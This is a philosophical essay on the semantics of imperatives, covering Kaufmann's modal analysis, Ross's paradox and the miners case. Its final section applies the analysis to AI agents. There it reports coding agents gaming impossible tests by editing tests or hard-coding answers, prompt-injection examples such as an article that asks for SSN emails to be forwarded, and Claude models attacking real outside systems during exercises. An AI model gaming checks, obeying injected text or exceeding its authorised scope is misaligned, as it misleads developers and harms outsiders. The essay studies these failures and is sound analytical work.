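The modal analysis handles most of these sentences by checking what happens in the best worlds. But the best worlds only determine when "close the door" is true, and it can be true in a world where the door stays open. Suppose that in the door model the parents have the same three wishes in all eight worlds, and the modal base allows all eight. Then whichever world is actual, the only best world is w1, where the door is closed, the baby is asleep and nothing is broken. So "you must close the door" is true even in w5, where the babysitter leaves the door open, and so is "close the door", which has the same truth condition. If leaving the door open made these sentences false, the babysitter could cancel the requirement by ignoring it.

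A babysitter might also close the door when nothing requires it, for example to stop a draught when the parents don't care about the door. The prejacent, that the babysitter closes the door, is then true, but "close the door" is false.

In 1944, the legal philosopher Alf Ross distinguished between an imperative being satisfied and being in force. Kaufmann's survey shows why the difference matters with the order "Jump out of the window, and land on the mattress." Anyone who satisfies this order has jumped out of the window, so if we consider only satisfaction, "Jump out of the window" seems to follow. But a firefighter willing to give the whole order may be unwilling to give the first half alone.

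On the modal analysis, an imperative is true when what it commands is required, which is close to what Ross meant by an imperative being in force. The analysis needs a further rule to specify what the addressee has to do to comply.

### Four worlds or one

Two rules are available:

- **Prejacent rule:** a world counts as compliance if and only if the prejacent is true in it.
- **Best-world rule:** a world counts as compliance if and only if it is one of the best worlds.

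In the door model, these rules disagree about three worlds:

| World | What happens | Prejacent rule | Best-world rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | The door is closed, the baby sleeps, nothing breaks | Compliance | Compliance |
| w2 | The door is closed and the baby sleeps, but a glass breaks | Compliance | No compliance |
| w3 | The door is closed and nothing breaks, but the baby wakes | Compliance | No compliance |
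| w4 | The door is closed, but the baby wakes and a glass breaks | Compliance | No compliance |
| w5 to w8 | The door stays open | No compliance | No compliance |

Suppose that in w2 the babysitter closes the door and an hour later drops a glass in the kitchen. The parents may be annoyed about the glass, but they can't complain that the babysitter didn't close the door. Suppose that in w3 the babysitter also closes the door, but a car alarm wakes the baby. On the best-world rule, the babysitter would not have complied in w3, because of the alarm.

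The best-world rule also can't distinguish one instruction from another. If an imperative is true, its prejacent is already true in all the best worlds, so it doesn't narrow down which worlds count as compliance. "Close the door", "keep the baby asleep" and "don't break anything" are all true relative to the parents' wishes, and under the rule only w1 counts as compliance with any of them. A babysitter who breaks a glass has then complied with none of them, but the parents would expect to be able to say which instruction the babysitter didn't follow.

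The best-world rule does even worse when the speaker has made a mistake. With the loud latch, w5, where the door stays open, is one of the best worlds. A parent who has forgotten about the latch may still say "close the door", and leaving the door open would then count as complying. Requiring the prejacent to be true as well would avoid this, but the babysitter who breaks a glass would still have failed to comply with any instruction.

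The best-world rule fits better when the babysitter is careless. Suppose the latch is quiet, but the babysitter slams the door and wakes the baby. "I closed it, as you asked" is true but a poor defence. On Kaufmann's account, the participants treat the parents' standard as decisive for what the babysitter does, and by that standard, closing the door quietly is better than slamming it.

If closing the door quietly and slamming it are separate alternatives in the decision problem, "close the door" rules out leaving it open but doesn't determine how to close it. In *Free choice is a form of dependence*, Kaufmann (2016) allows such partial answers only if the addressee may still be able to settle the rest of the problem in time to act. The obvious way for the babysitter to settle it is to consult the same standard, in which case they won't slam the door.

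This shows that slamming the door is a mistake, but not that it fails to comply with "close the door". We can say that the babysitter followed the instruction but disregarded the parents' wish, perhaps unspoken, for the baby to sleep. The prejacent rule keeps these two judgements separate. It also gives a sensible result in the mattress case, where someone told only "Jump out of the window" jumps and misses the mattress. That person has followed the instruction, and the fault lies with whoever gave it.

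Condoravdi and Lauer's definition of an imperative's content also supports the prejacent rule. They define the content as "the proposition that needs to become true for the imperative to be fulfilled". The content of "Leave!" is then that the addressee leaves, and it includes none of the speaker's other wishes. They leave open whether this proposition is the whole meaning of the imperative or only part of it, as it is for Kaufmann, so the definition is compatible with a hidden "must". The definition appears in a footnote about terminology, and they don't argue for it against the best-world rule. Still, under this definition four worlds count as compliance with "close the door", and the arguments about the glass and the car alarm support the same result.

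### Ross's paradox

A puzzle that Ross published in 1941 seems to be a problem for the prejacent rule. In standard logic, "You posted the letter" entails "You posted the letter or burned it". But "Post the letter" doesn't seem to entail "Post the letter or burn it".

On the standard semantics for "must", "Post the letter" entails "Post it or burn it". Suppose the letter can be posted, burned or left in a drawer, and the sender wants it posted. The addressee posts it in all the best worlds, so in all of them the addressee posts it or burns it, and "Post it or burn it" is true. Burning the letter makes the prejacent of this second imperative true, although the world where it burns isn't one of the best. Someone who burns the letter has therefore complied with "Post it or burn it" on the prejacent rule, which only requires the prejacent to be true, but with neither imperative on the best-world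 rule, which requires the world to be one of the best.

If someone is told "Post the letter" and burns it, the prejacent rule counts this as noncompliance, because the prejacent, "you post the letter", is false. The case therefore doesn't favor the best-world rule. Burning the letter does comply with "Post it or burn it", which follows from the original instruction. But complying with something that follows from an instruction isn't the same as complying with the instruction, just as "you posted it or burned it" can be true when "you posted it" is false. It is still puzzling that "Post it or burn it" follows, since anyone who says it seems to be permitting the addressee to burn the letter.

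A theorist can't simply add a principle that "you must post it or burn it" implies "you may burn it". The logician Georg Henrik von Wright saw in the 1960s that this would make everything permissible. "You must post it" would imply "you must post it or burn it", which would imply "you may burn it". The same reasoning would apply to any other action.

For statements, it is easy to explain why inferring "A or B" from "A" sounds odd. Someone who knows where a letter is hidden withholds information by saying "I slipped it between some of these books or I hid it under one of these pillows." That is a fair hint in a guessing game but a strange thing to say otherwise. This explanation doesn't work for imperatives, since nobody would call "Post the letter or burn it" a less informative version of "Post the letter".

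Kaufmann points out that Ross himself noticed his paradox with modal verbs as well as imperatives. "You ought to post the letter or burn it" doesn't seem to follow from "You ought to post the letter", just as "Post the letter or burn it" doesn't seem to follow from "Post the letter". Some authors have taken the paradox as evidence that imperatives don't express propositions, but it doesn't count against treating them like "must" sentences. It does mean that both need a better account of "or".

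### "Depending on whether they are still together"

Kaufmann first replies that "post it or burn it" doesn't always give the addressee a choice. In her example, B has written to congratulate a friend on a new relationship, and the letter has gone missing. A asks what to do with it if it turns up, and B answers, "Post it or burn it, depending on whether they are still together." B isn't leaving the choice to A. Similarly, someone giving directions can say "Take the bus or the tram, I can't remember which", and someone can silently wish "Please be a Stanford or an MIT graduate", meaning whichever degree the job requires.

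She proposes that a sentence with "or" introduces a set of alternatives, here "you must post it" and "you must burn it". A "depending on" phrase connects these to the possible answers to a question. For each answer, one of the alternatives has to hold, and the answers must not all lead to the same one. B's reply therefore amounts to two conditionals: if the couple are still together, post the letter, and if they aren't, burn it.

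Suppose the couple have split up and A posts the letter anyway. It is true that A posted it or burned it, but A hasn't followed the instruction. If the prejacent is "you post it or burn it", the prejacent rule wrongly counts this as compliance. If the sentence instead expresses two conditionals, only the one about splitting up applies, and its prejacent is that A burns the letter. So the prejacent rule works as long as the theory identifies the right prejacent.

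Kaufmann treats a free choice as another kind of dependence, where the alternative depends on what the addressee prefers. "Post it or burn it, as you like" means roughly that if you prefer to post it, you post it, and if you prefer to burn it, you burn it. She worries that this is too weak, because a guest who may take the bus or the boat, depending on their preferences, is surely also allowed to take the one they like less. She therefore uses effective preferences, the ones that guide what people do. A guest who dislikes boats but decides to take one has an effective preference for the boat. This works only if everyone assumes that the addressee will settle on one of the two options. Someone who leaves the letter in a drawer effectively prefers neither to post it nor to burn it, so neither conditional would apply.

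The step from "post it" to "post it or burn it" now fails. A speaker who says "post it or burn it" has to treat burning the letter as something that might be required, depending on the facts or on the addressee's choice. "Post it" gives no reason to think that burning it might be required. Kaufmann accepts that the same reasoning undermines the inference from "p" to "p or q" for ordinary statements, which is a large change to the meaning of "or".

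Kaufmann also has to explain why imperatives with "or" usually seem to offer a choice. If a mother tells her son "Do your homework or help your father in the kitchen!" and his father then says "Do your homework!", the son can fairly object that his mother had let him choose. The father can't reply that she meant one of the two but had forgotten which, as he could if she had said "You have to do your homework or you have to help your father". Kaufmann replies that when the speaker is issuing a requirement, "must" also needs an explicit phrase like "depending on" to rule out a choice, and that only reports of requirements easily do without one. One of the paper's reviewers didn't share her judgement that imperatives without such a phrase always offer a choice, but this matters less than it seems, because she only needs imperatives and "must" to behave alike.

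### Starting from compliance

Ross's paradox is also the main obstacle for theories that replace truth conditions with compliance conditions. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare developed the best-known early theory of this kind in the mid-twentieth century. According to Charlow's survey, Hare gave "you will close the door" and "close the door" the same propositional core. A speaker uses the first sentence to put this proposition forward as true and the second to put it forward as something to be made true. The addressee complies with the imperative in exactly the worlds where the proposition holds. This is the prejacent rule, except that Hare uses it to give the meaning of the imperative, and his analysis contains no "must".

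Hare's analysis has no "must", so he has trouble explaining why "Shut the door, although you may leave it open" is contradictory. He can't say that the two halves have incompatible compliance conditions, because nobody can comply with "you may leave it open".

Conditional imperatives cause another problem. If "If it rains, shut the window" has an ordinary conditional as its core, everyone complies with it on a dry day, even someone who plans to leave the window open when it rains. The philosopher Peter Vranas avoids this by giving each imperative separate conditions for compliance and violation. You comply if it rains and you shut the window, you violate the imperative if it rains and you don't, and you do neither if it stays dry.

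This seems right for a single instruction, but it complicates when two instructions count as consistent. "If Billy loves you, marry him" and "If Billy doesn't love you, don't marry him" are consistent, yet nobody can comply with both, because only one of the conditions can be met. Vranas therefore counts instructions as consistent if it is possible to avoid violating any of them. Charlow objects that the contradictory orders about Billy and the life preserver also pass this test, since nobody violates either as long as Billy stays out of the water.

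In *A logical account of free choice imperatives* (2013), Aloni and Ciardelli start with a theory much like Hare's and show where it fails. They replace worlds with conducts, each of which specifies completely which of the relevant actions someone performs. An imperative describes conducts much as a statement describes how things are. If one imperative entails another whenever every conduct that complies with the first also complies with the second, then "post the letter" wrongly entails "post it or burn it".

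In a puzzle from the logician Frank Veltman, one doctor tells a patient "Drink milk or apple juice", and another says "Don't drink milk." The patient can comply with both by drinking apple juice. But the doctors seem to disagree, and a patient who trusted both would be confused rather than satisfied that the answer was apple juice.

Aloni and Ciardelli conclude that an imperative also says something about which options are open. They introduce option sets, which are non-empty sets of conducts. An option set satisfies an imperative if it meets two conditions:

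- Every conduct in the set complies with the imperative.
- For each way of complying that the imperative mentions, the set contains a conduct that complies in that way and not in one of the others.

If the only people to call are Alf and Bea, these option sets satisfy each instruction:

| Instruction | Option sets that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| "Call Alf" | {Alf only}; {both}; {Alf only, both} |
| "Call Alf or Bea" | {Alf only, Bea only}; {Alf only, Bea only, both} |
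| "Call Alf, or Bea, or both" | {Alf only, Bea only, both} |
| "Don't call Alf or Bea" | {neither} |

No set satisfies both "Call Alf" and "Call Alf or Bea", so the two conflict and the first doesn't entail the second. The doctors disagree in the same way, since the first doctor leaves open drinking only milk and the second excludes it. But "Don't call Alf or Bea" still entails "Don't call Alf", as it should, because there is only one way to comply with a negative instruction.

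Aloni and Ciardelli support the requirement to comply in one way "and not in one of the others" with an example about a seminar. Suppose that to pass, students have to take an oral exam and also either give a presentation or write a paper. "To pass the seminar, write a paper or take an oral exam" is then bad advice because neither is enough by itself, even though all students who pass will take the exam and some will write papers.

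Option sets resemble sets of best worlds, since in both theories "close the door" requires that the addressee closes the door in every member of the set. But the set may leave out some ways of closing the door, so slamming it can comply with the instruction even if it isn't one of the options the parents had in mind. Aloni and Ciardelli let context determine whether the options are what the speaker wants or recommends, or what would achieve some goal, much as Kaufmann does with the ordering source.

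A defender of the modal analysis could therefore borrow Aloni and Ciardelli's second condition and require that "post it or burn it" be true only if A posts the letter in some of the best worlds and burns it in others. Kaufmann argues that this isn't enough for a free choice. In the lost letter example, the best worlds include some where the couple are together and A posts the letter, and others where they have split up and A burns it. This meets the condition, but A has no choice once the facts are settled. Kaufmann's own example is of someone who may take a bus or a boat, depending on the weather, and she says the argument also applies to Aloni and Ciardelli's theory.

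In *Compliance and Command I* (2018), the philosopher Kit Fine takes the meaning of an imperative to consist of the actions that comply with it and the actions that contravene it, rather than possible worlds. He applies truthmaker semantics, which explains a sentence's meaning by the parts of the world that make it true or false. Those parts have to be exactly relevant. Closing the door complies exactly with "close the door", but closing the door and singing doesn't, because the singing is irrelevant to the instruction. A possible world doesn't comply exactly either, because it contains everything else that happens.

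The dispute about w2, w3 and w4 then looks less important. In each of them the babysitter performs an action that complies with "close the door", and the broken glass or the waking baby is relevant to other instructions. A single slam of the door can comply with "close the door" and contravene "don't wake the baby". The prejacent rule gives the same result for each instruction, but Fine's approach also identifies what the babysitter did to comply.

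Truthmaker semantics also offers a more recent answer to Ross's paradox than Kaufmann's. Its defenders often ask whether one content is part of another. Applied to imperatives, instruction Y is part of instruction X if:

1. every action that complies with X includes an action that complies with Y, and
2. every action that complies with Y is included in an action that complies with X.

"Post the letter" is part of "post the letter and lock the door" because anyone who does both posts the letter, and posting the letter is included in doing both. Anyone who posts the letter also complies with "post it or burn it", but burning the letter isn't included in posting it. So "post it or burn it" isn't part of what the sender asked for, and explaining this doesn't require changing the modal analysis.

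However, "Jump out of the window" is still part of "Jump out of the window, and land on the mattress". The shorter instruction also follows from the longer one on the modal analysis, since if the addressee does both in all the best worlds, they jump in all of them. A firefighter who is reluctant to give the shorter instruction worries that the addressee may think it is enough, not that it is false or requires something extra.

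An account based on actions covers wishes less naturally. Nobody performs an action that complies with "Get well soon!", but a person can recover in a world whether or not anyone brings it about. Fine's *Compliance and Command III* extends the theory to conditional instructions of the form "if S then do X", where S can concern how things are or what else the person has done.

### The miners

If the best worlds are supposed to guide the addressee, we also have to know whose information determines which worlds are best. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made this question famous in 2010 with a case in which ten miners are trapped in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten survive, but if they block the other, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water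 divides between the shafts and only one drowns.

| What the rescuers do | Survivors if the miners are in A | Survivors if the miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

The right instruction is "Block neither shaft." But suppose the ordering source contains the wishes that at least one miner survives, that at least two survive, and so on up to ten. If the modal base leaves open which shaft the miners are in, the best worlds are those where the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in. "Block neither shaft" is therefore false. If the modal base includes the fact that the miners are in A, "Block shaft A" is true, although the rescuers could not know that the miners are there.

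On the best-world rule, rescuers who sensibly follow "Block neither shaft" don't comply with it, while a rescuer who ignores it and blocks the right shaft by chance does. The prejacent rule avoids this, since rescuers who block neither shaft have done what they were told no matter where the miners are, but it doesn't explain why the instruction was a good one.

Kaufmann tests imperatives directly with a version of the case. If everyone knows that the rescuers can't find out where the miners are in time, "Block the shaft they are in" is unacceptable, even though the rescuers block that shaft in all the best worlds. She explains this with the condition on partial answers. The instruction rules out blocking neither shaft but leaves open whether to block A or B, and the rescuers will have to act before they can base that choice on where the miners are. But an instruction to find out where the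 miners are and then "block shaft A or shaft B accordingly" is acceptable. It works like the instruction about the letter, so a rescuer who discovers that the miners are in A and then blocks B has not complied.

Her condition excludes a bad instruction, but "Block neither shaft" is still false unless the ranking depends on what people know. One way is to rank each action by how many miners it would save on average. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. The best worlds are then the ones where the rescuers block neither, so the instruction is true. This is the same kind of repair as in the umbrella and sunglasses example.

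The ranking still depends on someone's information. Suppose a coordinator on the surface has a signal, which the rescuers underground don't have, showing that the miners are in shaft A. The coordinator should say "Block shaft A." Relative to what the rescuers know, blocking neither shaft would be best, so the modal base has to include what the coordinator knows. That fits Kaufmann's condition that the speaker is an authority on what is required.

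She weakens this condition in the 2016 paper, so that the speaker only has to know what follows from the facts and the standard together. Suppose someone remembers that the A-train goes where you want to go, but has forgotten whether that is Harlem or Hoboken. They can still tell you "Take the A-train."

Kaufmann also argues that the modal base of an imperative contains only the relevant circumstances, not everything that has happened so far. She admits that nobody has worked out a general way to decide which circumstances are relevant. In the mine case, the right imperative is "Block neither shaft" if the modal base leaves out the miners' location, and "Block shaft A" if it includes it.

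Information can also change after the speaker has spoken. Suppose the coordinator has no signal and says "Block neither shaft", and the rescuers then hear knocking from shaft A. They should now block A and save all ten miners. If the best worlds depend on what the rescuers have just learned, the best-world rule counts blocking A as compliance with "Block neither shaft". It would be more natural to say that the rescuers disobeyed the instruction and were right to do so. The prejacent rule allows this description because, under that rule, what they were told to do stays the same even when the best thing to do changes.

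## Applying the analysis to instructions given to AI systems

A rescuer who hears knocking can disobey "Block neither shaft" and defend the decision afterwards. People now give imperatives to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own. Often nobody is watching when an agent faces a choice like the rescuer's.

No published work seems to apply a modal semantics of imperatives to instructions given to AI systems. The closest is *A Mimamsa Inspired Framework For Instruction Sequencing In AI Agents* (2025), which draws on a school of Indian philosophy known for its methods of interpreting ritual injunctions. The framework breaks each instruction into an action and an object and gives it a satisfaction status, including when instructions come in sequence, in parallel or as a choice. This is closer to Hare's compliance conditions than to Kaufmann's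 hidden "must". AI companies and the researchers who test their models don't talk about ordering sources or modal bases, so describing their findings in those terms extrapolates from Kaufmann's theory.

### "Make the tests pass"

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent "Make the tests pass." The tests are short programs that run the developer's code and compare its output with the expected output, and one of them fails because of a bug. The prejacent is that the agent gets the tests to pass. The developer wants the tests to pass, the code to do what its written specification says, and the test file to stay as it is. The agent has four options:

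| What the agent does | Tests pass | Code meets the specification | Test file unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | yes | yes | yes |
| Rewrites the failing test | yes | no | no |
| Adds a special case for the tested input | yes | no | yes |
| Stops and reports the bug | no | no | yes |

If the ordering source consists of these three wishes, the agent makes the tests pass by fixing the bug in all the best worlds, so "make the tests pass" is true. An agent that rewrites the failing test also makes the prejacent true, but the resulting world is not one of the best. Like the babysitter who slams the door, it has complied under the prejacent rule but not under the best-world rule.

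A defender of the prejacent rule might say that "the tests" means the tests the developer had when giving the instruction, and that those still don't pass if the agent rewrites one. That seems a fair reading, but in the special case, where the code returns the expected answer for the tested input and wrong answers for everything else, the developer's own tests do pass.

The list of wishes also gives the wrong result if the agent can't find the fix. The first row then drops out, and adding a special case satisfies every wish that stopping satisfies, plus one more. Kratzer's rule therefore ranks the special case as best, although most developers would much rather hear about the bug. The list leaves out the wish to know whether the code works. If we add it, the special case and the honest report are both among the best worlds, because each satisfies a wish that the other doesn't. To make the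 report the only best option, the ordering source has to rank knowing about the bug above having the tests pass.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass tests that they could pass only by cheating. It adapts two existing programming benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, where the agent writes a single function, and SWE-bench, where it repairs software spread over several files. A language model changed the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a test requires one wrong value, for example 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different outputs for the same input.

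On SWE-bench, the researchers kept only tasks where the original correct solution failed the changed tests. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the specification, so any pass counted as cheating.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The agents cheated by editing the tests, adding special cases, making the code give different answers on repeated calls, or redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all four methods.

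In modal terms, the contradiction removes the worlds where correct code passes the original tests. Three main options remain:

- The agent writes correct code and reports the faulty test, so the tests fail.
- The agent writes correct code and edits the faulty test.
- The agent leaves the test alone and adds a special case.

Each option satisfies two of the developer's original three wishes, and none ranks above another, as with the loud latch in the nursery. "Make the tests pass" is therefore false, and the unranked list of wishes leaves the agent free to choose any of the options. One of the prompts that Zhong and colleagues tried supplies the missing priority: "A correct implementation is more important than passing flawed tests." If we sort the worlds first by whether the code is correct, and then by whether the test file is unchanged, the honest report is the only option left.

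The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest, which told them to stop and explain, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 33 per cent. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated 66 per cent of the time under a looser prompt and 54 per cent under the strict one.

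The two loosest prompts in ImpossibleBench both asked for code that follows the specification, so adding a special case broke an explicit instruction. GPT-5 and o3 cheated at high rates under both prompts, although only one included the words "pass all tests", so the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that the agents took "make the tests pass" too literally. It shows that these 2025 models often broke written rules, but it doesn't measure how they behave when the developer says only "make the tests pass". The cheating rate also counts agents that correct a faulty test together with agents that hide a bug, although the first group has at least written correct code.

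Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting what the agents could do. Agents with read-only access to the tests could no longer cheat by rewriting them, but could still add special cases. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks. These measures remove worlds from the modal base, so they work even if the agent ranks the remaining worlds badly.

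### What the AI companies ask for

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, requires a model to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording (OpenAI 2025). One risk it lists is that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Deleting them satisfies a literal reading of the prejacent, so the model has to consider wishes the user never mentioned to see why doing so would be wrong.

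OpenAI also limits what a model may do with those wishes. It may not pursue goals on its own in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest how to approach the colleague but must not send a message itself. In the nursery model, it is as necessary relative to the parents' wishes that the baby is asleep as that the door is closed, but the parent told the babysitter only to close the door. An agent that treated every such necessity as an instruction would pursue all of its user's goals, including those it was not asked to pursue.

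OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models have to do more than interpret specific instructions, because they will meet situations that the instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage that warns against two opposite mistakes: a model that "follows instructions only literally" fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that they would change their mind as a decision they have made.

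Anthropic sets out its expectations for its Claude models in what it calls a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, and the October revision probably widened this contrast. If so, OpenAI writes down more of the ranking in advance, while Anthropic relies more on the model to judge what matters. This is one commentator's summary, and it doesn't show that the companies want different behaviour in a particular case. If a test contradicts its specification, for example, a rule about following the user's intent and a commitment to honesty would both favour telling the developer about the conflict.

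These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### Imperatives from a web page

An AI agent reads many imperatives from sources that have no authority over it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The assistant should write the summary and ask whether the user wants the emails forwarded.

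The attacker's request to forward the emails has the same grammar as a real instruction. On the modal analysis it may even be true, since the assistant forwards the emails in all the worlds that best satisfy the attacker's wishes. But those wishes are not a decisive standard, meaning one that the participants take to settle what the addressee does. An assistant can therefore understand the request, and believe that the attacker's wishes require it, without having any reason to act on it, just as the babysitter can know Grandma's rules without having any reason to follow them.

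OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Rules that only the Spec can set have the highest authority, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then the application developer's, then the user's. Below these are guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. Web pages, tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. Mowshowitz finds this order fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version.

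OpenAI's rule differs from Kaufmann's condition, under which a standard is decisive if the participants take it to be. If an assistant read a web page and came to treat the attacker's wishes as decisive, it would meet its side of that condition, and the imperative could work as a command. Kaufmann describes when imperatives succeed, whereas OpenAI wants to say when they should succeed. OpenAI's rule also avoids the problem of the private who refuses a sergeant's order, because under it a message's authority doesn't depend on whether the addressee accepts it.

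Web pages also contain advice, which can be useful even if it has no authority. If an installation guide says "Restart the server", Kaufmann's analysis can treat this as a claim about what the reader's goals require, and an agent can check whether the claim is true. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a web page recommends visiting a URL that contains their social security number and income. Following the advice might answer the question, but it would also expose the number. Relative to everything the user wants, including privacy, the imperative is false, so the assistant should look for another source.

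Users can also give a web page their authority. Suppose a user says "Follow the instructions on our wiki", and an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask for confirmation before turning it off. The user has made the wiki part of the ordering source, but only on the assumption that their IT department wrote it. When the assistant has good reason to doubt that assumption, it can't assume the user's authority covers the new instruction.

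The order of authority also settles some conflicts that an unranked list of wishes leaves open. Higher-level instructions override lower ones, and at the same level a later instruction overrides an earlier one. In the loud latch example, if a parent says "Keep the baby asleep" and then "Close the door", the agent would close the door, whereas adding the second wish to the list produced a tie. The overridden request may still influence how the agent acts. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a maths tutor to give only hints, and a student demands a full step-by-step solution. The approved reply withholds the solution but offers to work through the problem one step at a time.

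### When the instructor is wrong about the facts

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises where the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

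Which worlds are best depends on what the modal base contains. If it contains what the testers believed, then in the worlds it allows, every machine the model can reach is part of the exercise, and attacking one harms nobody. If it contains the facts, including that some of those machines belong to outsiders, the best worlds exclude attacks on those machines. If it contains the evidence available to the model, the result depends on how strong that evidence was.

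The testers' beliefs are the least plausible choice. On Kaufmann's account, a speaker is supposed to know what the standard requires, and these testers were wrong about a fact directly relevant to it. A babysitter who notices the latch can say "But that will wake the baby!", and a model that detects a real network should likewise report it and stop.

Anthropic eventually judged its models mainly by the evidence available to them. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased, since there was considerable evidence to the contrary. In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely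 to recognise that the system was real. Making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Two of the other incidents involved different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it wasn't. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its modal base correctly included the fact that the company was real, but it was wrong about what the testers had authorised. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

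Judging the models only by the facts would also make it hard to learn anything from simulated tests. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulations. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30 per cent. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. No outsider could come to harm, so by the facts these models did nothing harmful. Anthropic is still concerned, because a model that is too quick to believe it is in a simulation could do the same thing when it isn't. It is cautious, though, about how far the results generalise.

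As in the miners case, the evidence has to include how likely each possibility is. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 point and breaking into a real system costs 1,000. If the probability that the system is real is p, the expected value of attacking it is:

1 − 1,000p

Stopping is worth 0, so attacking is better only if p is below one in a thousand. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation should stop, because attacking has an expected value of −9. The numbers are invented, but they show that "this is probably a simulation" isn't a good enough reason to go ahead. Anthropic found several places where Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way. The model was checking whether its plan would succeed in both cases, when it should have checked whether the plan would hurt anyone if the internet was real.

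OpenAI has a rule for its own models that avoids part of this calculation. Under the 2026 version, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task is described as a simulation. The model therefore has to choose as though the modal base contained only worlds where its actions have consequences. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. That matters here because the models were trying to break into the system, so the break-in was not a side effect. The exception for explicit instructions could also be a problem, because a tester might well trigger it by mistakenly writing "Nothing you do here has real effects, so act accordingly."

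### What if the agent guesses wrong about the best worlds?

The best-world rule has some appeal in these cases, because it counts hidden bugs and attacks on outsiders as failures to comply. But it has serious disadvantages for AI systems, one of which is that compliance would depend on standards nobody has stated. An agent would fail to comply if the developer happened to dislike the way it names its variables. The developer can check whether the tests pass, but not whether the agent has reached a world that no other allowed world outranks, and the agent can't know all the developer's wishes.

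A worse problem is that the agent's guess about those wishes could replace the instruction. Suppose the developer says "Make the tests pass", and the agent decides that the developer would be better off if it rewrote the whole program first. If compliance means reaching the best worlds, the agent will think it is complying when it starts the rewrite. Repeating the instruction may not help, since the agent can treat the repetition as more evidence about what the developer wants. OpenAI warns against this kind of private decision. The incidents also suggest that biased reasoning can lead a model to guesses that let it continue with its task. Opus 4.7, for instance, almost never questioned its assumption that the company was part of the exercise.

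A defender of the modal analysis can reply that an agent needs the best worlds to decide how to act, but not to define compliance. The prejacent rule can do that. The agent could then proceed as follows:

1. Add the prejacent to the wishes it attributes to the speaker, if it isn't already there.
2. If the prejacent is true in all the best worlds, carry out the instruction in one of the ways found in those worlds.
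3. If it isn't, tell the speaker about the conflict before doing anything costly.

When the agent can fix the bug, under the second step it must do so and must not rewrite the test. When the tests contradict the specification, "make the tests pass" is false, and under the third step the agent must report the problem. The agent can use its guesses to rule out bad ways of following an instruction, or to decide to ask a question, but never to justify doing something else and calling that compliance. An agent that stops an exercise because the target turns out to be real is right to stop, but it hasn't carried out its instruction and can say so.

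Nobody appears to have tested this procedure, though parts of it resemble OpenAI's rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that under the new Model Spec, preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also wants a model to ask before potentially costly actions if an instruction seems mistaken or contrary to what the user intends. OpenAI recognises that asking about every step would be impractical and could train users to approve requests without reading them.

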